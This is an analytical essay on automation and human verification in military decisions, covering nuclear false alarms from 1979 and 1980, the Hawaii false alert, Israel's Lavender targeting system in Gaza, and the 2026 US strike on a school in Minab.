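Two kinds of sensor can agree and still mislead, because they can detect a launch but can't always show what the rocket carries or why it was fired. The Norwegian rocket was real, so a satellite in the right place would have confirmed the radar's report. In an earlier case, officers needed a few more minutes of tracking rather than another sensor. The Soviet Union test-fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, and at first the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the threat assessment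 conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

They might not always have those minutes, because a missile from a nearby submarine could destroy radars and command posts before the second kind of sensor had reported. The National Security Archive also cites Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, who argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s when American plans began to include launching during an attack. A president who wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land cannot wait for a nuclear explosion, which is the most certain evidence of an attack.

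The precautions can create danger too. American crews started their engines to protect the bombers, but Soviet officers might have mistaken this for preparations for an attack. When reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether this could start a chain reaction, an unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter in November 1979 that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. The letter may have been partly propaganda, but the danger was real.

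### When a rehearsal becomes the alarm

The November 1979 alarm came from a test meant to improve the warning system. According to the U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*, the plan was to simulate a world war on an off-line backup. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO. On 6 June 1980, NORAD set off another false alarm while trying to find the cause of the one three days earlier. It ran its computers in the same configuration, the error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

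Two tests also went wrong in March 1980, but the staff recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. In the first, a radar computer mistook a simulated missile for a real one. In the second, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent out test data as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that a general was monitoring each test. For the second, NORAD had also told everyone involved 72 hours ahead, set up a shared voice line and turned on lights to mark the test.

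Hawaii's emergency agency had much weaker precautions on 13 January 2018. A night-shift supervisor ran a missile drill without notice as the day shift took over. The Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that he played a recording that began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". The day supervisor had misunderstood who was taking part, so nobody was properly overseeing the day staff. One officer said he believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu, clicked to confirm it, and sent phones across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way.

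The agency learned from the military within about three minutes that there was no missile. The correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, because the agency had not prepared a message for withdrawing a false alert or rehearsed what to do after discovering one. The agency later introduced a second person's approval before sending, which would have given someone a chance to catch the mistake.

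Advance notice makes a drill less realistic, because people who know it is coming will be more alert than usual. But a surprise drill is reasonable only if the equipment cannot send live warnings or move forces. Labeling the messages is not enough, since the officer in Hawaii missed the label on the recording.

### Proposals to use AI in warning

According to Amoroso and colleagues, nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches from sensor data, spot preparations for a launch, or select responses. They doubt that faster detection would give leaders more time. They add that a state that wrongly but sincerely believes it is under attack may claim self-defence, and that lawyers have barely examined how that claim would apply if the belief came from an error in nuclear warning software.

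In June 1980, officers at SAC found the error by comparing processed data from NORAD with data directly from the sensors. If an AI system combined satellite and radar data into a single estimate, and officers saw only the estimate, they could not make that comparison. The software might be more accurate on average, but its rare mistakes could be harder to find. Developers could avoid this by keeping the two sensor displays separate and using AI as an additional source, although officers would then have one more source to check.

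Training the software would also be difficult. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so developers would have to use data from test launches and simulations. A model trained on simulated attacks could classify the exercise data of November 1979 as a real attack with high confidence.

The case for AI is stronger for tasks further from the warning itself. For example, software could search diplomatic notices of planned rocket launches and show a radar crew the relevant one. If it failed to find a notice, the crew would be no worse off than the Russians were in 1995, as long as they did not treat this as proof that none existed.

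### Commitments to human control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but some promises cover more than others. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The White House framework of 2024 used the same words. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the United States and China together, but it is narrower because it covers the decision and not the information behind it. A president could order a launch because AI software had wrongly reported an attack, and the decision would still meet the terms of the statement.

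Russia is not a party to either statement. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that was closer to fully automatic than any the United States is known to have used. According to the National Security Archive, it could launch a semi-automatic strike if, for example, nuclear bombs were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few officers in a bunker still had to act, but they would have had few ways to check what had happened.

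American law places only limited restrictions on AI in nuclear decisions. The defence act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. Senator Edward Markey and others introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have denied federal money for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The Senate's draft defence act for 2027 also contains limits on AI in nuclear decisions, but they are not yet law. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

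None of these commitments sets a standard for the evidence a leader must have. It would help if states also promised that no AI system will be the only source of a warning, or the only link between the sensors and the people assessing their data. States could do this without revealing how their sensors work, although other states would have trouble verifying it.

### How much does survival prove?

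Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the warning system was fundamentally sound, because people had caught the machine's error before it could do harm. He told Carter in 1980 that more false alarms were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued despite the repairs.

A few good outcomes reveal little about the risk. If each of the four alarms had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had about a 66 per cent chance of surviving all of them. The longer record helps only somewhat. Even with a 1 per cent risk of a mistaken launch every year, the chance of having none between 1960 and 2026 would be about even. The record may also be biased, because a catastrophe might have left nobody to study it.

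The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the circumstances were lucky. If one of the false alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in relations, officers might have launched bombers or done worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* warns that errors could one day combine to make a false warning convincing. In 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was troubled by officials' "complacency" in handling such alarms.

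The objection is right about the overall risk, but the reasons for dismissing each alarm are also evidence. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in computers and communications, and working sensors showed no attack. Checking the sensors should catch that kind of fault again, however many missiles the screen shows. Petrov's reasoning was less reliable. He doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he would not have had that reason if a fault had shown 1,400, as the American screens did in 1979. None of the four cases involved the hardest situation, in which both kinds of sensor appear to confirm an attack during a crisis and the president has a few minutes to decide.

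## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza

During the nuclear alarms, a missile's flight time limited how long officers could check a warning. Israeli officers who chose targets for air strikes on Gaza in late 2023 often had no such deadline, because many of the targets were suspected militants at home. But one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. His account comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 and its partner Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

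The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. According to Abraham, in earlier wars the Israeli army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers built a case against each one by hand. After the attack, the army decided to bomb members of Hamas's military wing in their homes regardless of rank. The target list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and the army turned to software to fill it.

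### People and buildings

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics, which could include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the method was probably "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers label some known members and leave everyone else unlabelled.

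A high score therefore showed only that a person resembled militants. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in ways similar to militants. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. A lower threshold catches more militants but also more civilians. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer among them, called B., described this as a peak and said the number changed with the threshold. Nobody has published how many of the people marked were attacked by the army.

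A separate system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings and other structures as targets, such as tunnels and militants' homes. According to The Washington Post, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped them bomb 12,000 targets. An approver must find out what a building is used for when reviewing a Gospel target, and whether a person belongs to an armed group when reviewing a Lavender target. The systems overlapped in practice, as The Washington Post describes Gospel as an umbrella system that also drew on Lavender's estimates. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted officers when those people went home, so a person's score could lead to the bombing of a house.

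### What an officer checked in 20 seconds

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

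The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He said he had "zero added value as a human", spending 20 seconds on each target and checking dozens a day.

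Target validation checks that a proposed target is what the record says it is, is lawful to attack and still serves the operation. Listening for a man's voice covers very little of that. It would miss most of Lavender's mistakes, which B. said arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

B.'s approval was subject to a separate estimate of civilian deaths, and software produced much of that estimate too. The software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. A house with ten pre-war residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as having five. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

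It is unclear how long this went on. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. Other sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. One said that some weeks later the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking list.

### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF rejected the account in a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person was one. It said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the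 expected harm to civilians. In June 2024, a paper on data processing by the IDF named Habsora and Lavender as tools the IDF used.

The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the Israeli officer who headed AI and data science at Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit. He described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

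The denial about checking is harder to assess, because the IDF described what its directives required, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be true if commanders allowed a shortcut that the written rules did not.

### What later reporting supports

A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation needed was that the target was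 male.

Kahn and colleagues cite The Washington Post's investigation when they write that the account of approvals in seconds "was likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They are right that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but the investigation also supports the more serious part of Abraham's account, that officers sometimes checked only a target's sex. It does not mention confidence levels, and the best evidence for those comes from Abraham's own sources, who described the sample check and the changing threshold.

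The Guardian ran a story at the same time as Abraham's, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the paper, as Fortune (2024) notes. It therefore adds little independent confirmation, much like the second Patriot battery that reported the same false missile. The main claims have the following support:

| Claim | Support in Abraham's investigation | Support elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people as likely militants | Several officers | The Washington Post (three people); the 2023 lecture describes a similar tool |
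| It marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | No figure in The Washington Post |
| It was right in 90 per cent of a sample | Unnamed sources, including B. | No figure in The Washington Post |
| An approval took 20 seconds | B. alone | The Washington Post gives three minutes to five hours |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | Several officers | One person, who said this happened at certain times |
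| Officers lowered the threshold on slow days | B. alone | The lecture confirms only that staff set a threshold |

The witnesses are anonymous, so some may have spoken to both news organisations. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

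Analyses from 2025 and 2026 mainly reinterpret this evidence. A 2025 yearbook article from the Mediterranean policy institute IEMed bases its description of the two systems on the 2023 and 2024 investigations. Kahn and colleagues (2026) and Amoroso and colleagues (2026) also rely on that reporting but draw different conclusions from it.

### Too little time or an accepted error rate

An officer might approve a wrong target because he had too little time to find the mistake, or because his commanders had decided to accept a certain share of mistakes and had not asked him to look for them. More time would help only in the first case.

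Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and one of those ten is a woman. An officer who only checks for a man's voice removes her and approves the other nine. He would approve the same nine if he had 20 minutes for each target instead of 20 seconds but made only that check. To catch those nine errors, he would need the intelligence behind the score, some way to learn who was using the phone, and the authority to reject a target on those grounds.

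Time does not seem to have been B.'s main constraint. By his figures, checking even 90 targets a day at 20 seconds each would have taken only half an hour. He may have had other work, but he said the army had adopted the short check as a protocol because Lavender was usually right. Another of Abraham's sources said "mistakes were treated statistically". A third defended the policy, saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that in war one had to accept the software's margin of error.

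Officers were also under pressure to work fast. B. said superiors shouted at his team for more targets, and that on days with too few, the army attacked people with lower scores. This pressure may explain why commanders adopted the policy, but easing it would not have changed what officers checked unless commanders also raised the threshold, required a second source again, or stopped bombing junior militants at home. Lack of time better explains weak checking by the analysts in The Washington Post's account who still had to confirm each prediction, if some of them had three minutes for a case that needed hours.

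Some errors arose after the approval. One source described to Abraham a case in which a target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. A longer review before the strike would have made the information about his location even older unless someone also checked the house again just before the attack.

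Commanders who accept an error rate need to know what it is. An accuracy estimate of 90 per cent from a sample of 400 would be fairly precise, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the sample tested affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, and the result applied only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose a threshold selects 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. If officers lower it and add 10,000 people, 3,000 of them wrongly, the overall error rate rises from 10 to about 17 per cent.

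Abraham mentions no sample later than the one that produced the 90 per cent figure. His sources also said the army stopped checking the results of strikes on suspected junior militants, so it often did not know whether it had killed the target, let alone whether he was a militant. Commanders who relied on the 90 per cent figure after lowering the threshold therefore accepted an error rate they had not measured.

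The best argument for the policy is that people make mistakes too. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That concern is reasonable, but nobody has published an error rate for human analysts doing the same work. A 10 per cent error rate also means far more wrong names on a longer list, with four on a list of 40 senior commanders and 3,700 on a list of 37,000. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that human decisions caused the deaths in Gaza, and the choices of threshold and list size are consistent with that view.

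### The duty to take feasible precautions

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the duty as customary law, which binds all states. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so soldiers under fire are required to do less to verify a target than a headquarters planning a strike.

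Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Whether an attack was lawful depends partly on whether the commander knew, or should have known, that the target might be civilian. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) make this point in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, which is mainly about an American strike in Iran, but it applies here too. The sample check gave Israeli commanders some reason to trust Lavender, but it also showed that about one name in ten was wrong. Human Rights Watch adds that the law presumes people to be civilians, whereas Lavender treated them as suspects based on their contacts and behaviour. The law does not specify what probability is enough to overcome that presumption.

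Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violated the duty to take precautions. They also argue that, by using a system with a known error rate, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it was forbidden to attack. In their view, this broke the rules on proportionality and on distinguishing civilians from fighters, and could amount to war crimes.

The first conclusion is stronger than the second. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes and is 99 per cent sure of each target, the chance of at least one mistake is over 99.99 per cent. Near-certainty of some error cannot by itself make a campaign unlawful, since hardly any army could meet that standard. A better test is whether the army skipped checks it could have made.

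*Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the check on a target's sex superficial. The army knew how to check more thoroughly, since it had previously required two sources and watched houses to count the people inside, although its lists were much shorter then. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the targeting centre around the clock. If half of them had spent 12 hours a day on half-hour checks, they could have reviewed 37,000 names in a little over ten days.

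The IDF responds that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and that its analysts must examine each target independently. If they did, the army could have met its duty to verify who the target was, even when Lavender first suggested the name. Much of the legal dispute therefore depends on the factual question of whether analysts carried out these examinations. Human Rights Watch also argues that phone location data is not accurate enough to show that a particular person is in a particular house.

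An army also can't convincingly argue that it had too many targets for proper checks to be feasible if it chose to target tens of thousands of junior militants and could have attacked fewer of them, or attacked them later. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if rapid targeting becomes normal, it may change what commanders and lawyers regard as feasible. An army could then reduce how much checking it had to do on each target by adding more names to the list.

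## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

Software proposed the targets that Israeli officers approved in Gaza, but the first mistake in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was a human error made years earlier. An American military database still listed a school as part of the naval base next door. Planners used software to build strike lists quickly from such records, and nobody checked what the building was now used for.

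Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School during lessons on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a provincial governor who put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing started. Satellite photos described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that blasts also struck at least five buildings at a base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

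The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not published its report, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. The two most detailed accounts are a CNN report from July and a later Bloomberg News investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Both blame an outdated record, but they emphasise different later failures.

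### Who fired, and how many people died

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the school and its grounds, but Just Security counts three and says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved pupils after the first explosion.

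The death tolls differ mainly because some are early figures. In March, Iranian authorities said at least 175 people had died, and state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had been killed. In early April, the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this toll down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Although many reports describe a girls' school, 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys.

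WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same figures for the total, the children and the teachers, and attributes them to Drop Site News. Drop Site News interviewed survivors and rescuers but may have taken its numbers from the prosecutor. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's figure of 120 covers only pupils, so the difference could be a few children who were not pupils. CNN was still citing the state media figures in July, which is why some accounts continue to give a total of nearly 200.

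### From an intelligence record to an approved target

Just Security lists the six phases of targeting in American doctrine. The commander sets objectives, and staff develop and prioritise targets. They then analyse which weapons could achieve the desired effect, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

The Minab error probably got through in the second phase, target development, when staff must confirm that a proposed target is a lawful military objective, which includes checking its current status. The core of target validation is a review of intelligence from all sources. Just Security notes that, under doctrine, officers should do this review with current data and not simply accept the label in a database. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual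 on these standards, which includes a warning in bold type that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the label marking the Minab building as military. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, turned the DIA's data into coordinates for the strike. Military lawyers at each level of command check that proposed targets are lawful, and a commander approves them. According to Just Security, the officers, the lawyers and the commander share responsibility for verifying the target, even though the DIA provided the label.

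The successive reviews in this sequence may amount to only one check. Suppose five reviewers each miss one error in five. If they work independently, all five will miss about one error in 3,000. But if all five rely on the same database entry and check nothing else, they will all miss an error in it.

### Where Maven fits

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is decision-support software that brings these steps together on one digital map. It combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders and their staff use it to plan and coordinate operations. According to the Los Angeles Times, it comes after the intelligence that goes into the process and before the later reviews.

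Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in a video in March. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that it identified possible targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders. Staff had previously done this by hand, moving detections between eight or nine systems. Lyngaas's sources said that other AI tools, including Anthropic's model Claude, also sifted data and flagged potential targets in the Iran war.

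The armed forces value Maven mostly for its speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 people in an Army corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, wrote in March that AI tools could finish in seconds what had taken hours or even days, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, said Centcom had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 2,000 by 5 March.

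On 21 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every American regional command, not only Centcom, already used the software and that the deputy defence secretary wanted to give it stable, long-term funding.

Maven sped up some steps more than others. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Software is well suited to arranging a thousand records and matching them to a commander's aims, but finding out whether a record is still true takes new evidence, such as a recent photograph, and someone to look at it. If the list takes minutes and the checking still takes hours, the checking determines how soon the strikes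 can start, and commanders in a hurry will want to skip it.

### A record that was years out of date

In 2013 the building was still part of the Guard's compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. According to Just Security, the watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened and the walls painted blue and pink. Satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and images from December 2025 show dozens of people apparently playing in the yard. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Anyone who thought the building might be a school could have confirmed it without secret intelligence.

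At least one American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, according to Bloomberg, and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. SAN, summarising CNN's July report, says that an analyst's note about the fence and the school was in a separate intelligence tool. The people who built the strike list used the official database, which did not include the note.

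The analyst's discovery therefore made no difference for almost seven years. A better system would have automatically reopened the target's record in response to such a note, or at least displayed the note beside it. Officials have not publicly explained why the two systems were separate or said whether the analyst tried to tell anyone else.

### The warnings and the rush

The official databases contained warnings that some Iranian target records were old and that someone needed to review the intelligence again before using it. CNN's sources named two databases with these warnings, the older Modernized Integrated Database and its intended replacement, an AI-supported platform called MARS. Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the CNN report, adds that a senior officer had to approve putting a flagged site on the strike list.

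Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had approved some of these targets anyway, including the one in Minab. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied this.

The warnings may have been too common to attract much attention. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. When the same warning appears on hundreds of records, a commander can infer that some of them are probably wrong, but cannot tell from the warning which site has since become a school.

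Analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the greatest threat to American forces. This order made sense because a launcher may have moved since the day before. But it left fixed sites with old records at the back of the queue, and commanders attacked some of those sites on the first day, before analysts had cleared the queue.

Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which shortened the time for finalising targets. According to CNN's account, as reported by China's state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began.

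### What staff expected of the software

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why the staff expected this.

If the account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. A missing alert is reassuring only if the software checks for that kind of problem and usually detects it. The crew of the *Gettysburg* drew the wrong conclusion from a missing friendly signal because they did not know the equipment was failing, whereas Centcom's software may have been working as intended.

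Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often form their own ideas of what the tools do, which can differ from what the contract says.

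No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir's reply does not resolve the question of training and design, since officers do not learn from a contract what information is missing from their screens. Several former senior military officials work for Palantir, some of them at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. Either Palantir or Centcom could have told users plainly that Maven did not check the age of its intelligence, but there is no public record of whether anyone did.

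This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases carried warnings that the records were old, staff should not have needed Maven to find that out. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over when the records entered Maven. Or perhaps senior commanders saw the warnings and waived them, while more junior staff saw only the resulting list and assumed that somebody or something had checked it. Publishing the investigation could settle this. Engineers could fix Maven's display if the warnings were lost on the way in, but a better display would have changed little if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead.

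After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inaccuracies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it caught or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm. The function gives staff a better reason to rely on Maven than they had in February. They will probably rely on it more, so they need to know how often the function fails.

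### The reviewers who were not there

The Pentagon had teams that looked for civilians near a target. They mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed who might be present and suggested ways to attack that were less dangerous for civilians. The Biden administration expanded this work, known as civilian harm mitigation, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. SAN, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people were assigned to the work at its height, including about 30 at a specialist centre.

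Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, although ProPublica reported that the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

Officials involved in the investigation said no member of these teams had reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not required.

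A hypothetical example illustrates how the cuts could slow reviews. If a first look at each site took ten minutes, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours. Ten people working ten-hour days could finish in under two days, while one person would need almost 17. But a full team could have helped only if planners had sent it the list.

Bloomberg calls it unclear whether a review would have saved the school. A competent review would probably have raised questions, because mapping the civilian surroundings means looking at what is there now, and recent images showed a school yard in use. The reviewers' job was also to look for civilians, while the targeting staff were looking for military sites. But a reviewer who used only the DIA's label and an old map might have approved the site too.

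### Weighing the explanations

Bad data is the one cause that everyone accepts. If the record had been correct, nobody would have aimed at the building. But outdated records are a known hazard. Just Security notes that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. The databases carried warnings because their designers expected records to go out of date. The error began with bad data, but it lasted until the missiles hit because of later decisions.

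There is weaker evidence that overreliance on software was a separate cause. It comes from officials involved in the investigation, who anonymously described what some staff expected of Maven. While the inquiry was still under way, Just Security noted that officials thought an AI tool was unlikely to have caused the error. If staff had expected nothing from Maven, they might have checked the records themselves, but with so little time they might have approved the list anyway. Just Security itself is concerned that software can give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible, since an entry looks better supported in a modern system that combines 150 sources than in an ageing database.

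Maven contributed more clearly by making the pace possible, and a tool can contribute to an error in this way even if all its output is correct. Without Maven, staff might not have been able to prepare a thousand strikes in the time available, and the school's record might have stayed in the queue until an analyst reached it.

Haste explains more, because it gives a common reason why analysts left fixed sites until last, commanders waived the warnings and nobody added the missing review. Commanders can argue that the attack depended on surprise and speed. According to Bloomberg, they wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval forces could threaten shipping in the Gulf. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that online maps show quarters for a Guard coastal missile unit about 165 yards from the school.

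That argument justifies a quick attack on the base, but not on a building whose record nobody had checked. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and Centcom had already bombed Iran in 2025, so planners had long had reason to keep their Iranian records up to date. This was what Amoroso and colleagues call an induced scarcity of time.

If analysts needed 15 minutes to compare each of 1,000 records with a recent image, the checking would have taken 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. A full review using every intelligence source might take four hours per record, which would occupy the same 25 people for 16 days. That would have been a serious delay in the last week of February, but manageable over the previous year. Commanders could also have attacked the verified targets first and held back the rest.

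The missing reviewers matter, but less than the haste, because their review was optional and its result uncertain, while the databases already contained an instruction to recheck the intelligence. This account depends on sources with something at stake. Officers may prefer to blame political leaders or a contractor, opponents of the staff cuts have reason to stress the cuts' role, and Palantir has a product to defend.

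### The check that could have caught the error

The table compares the points at which someone might have stopped the strike, according to the published accounts.

| Check | What it could have revealed | Why it did not stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update of the record | The school had been separate from the base for about ten years | Analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first |
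| The analyst's note of 2019 | Someone had altered the site | It was in a system with no link to the main database |
| Warning on old records | The intelligence needed a new review | Senior commanders approved the targets anyway |
| Planning in Maven | Possibly a conflict between the record and newer data | Staff expected an alert that Palantir says was not its job to provide |
| Civilian-harm review | Children were using the site | No reviewer examined it |
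| Legal review | Whether the target, as described, was lawful | A review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the error |

The warning on old records was the best opportunity to catch the mistake. It applied before the strike, following it meant taking the right action, and a senior officer had to decide before the target could go on the list. An analyst who followed it and opened the images from December 2025 would have seen people in the yard. The 2019 note was more specific, but nobody could act on it without knowing it existed.

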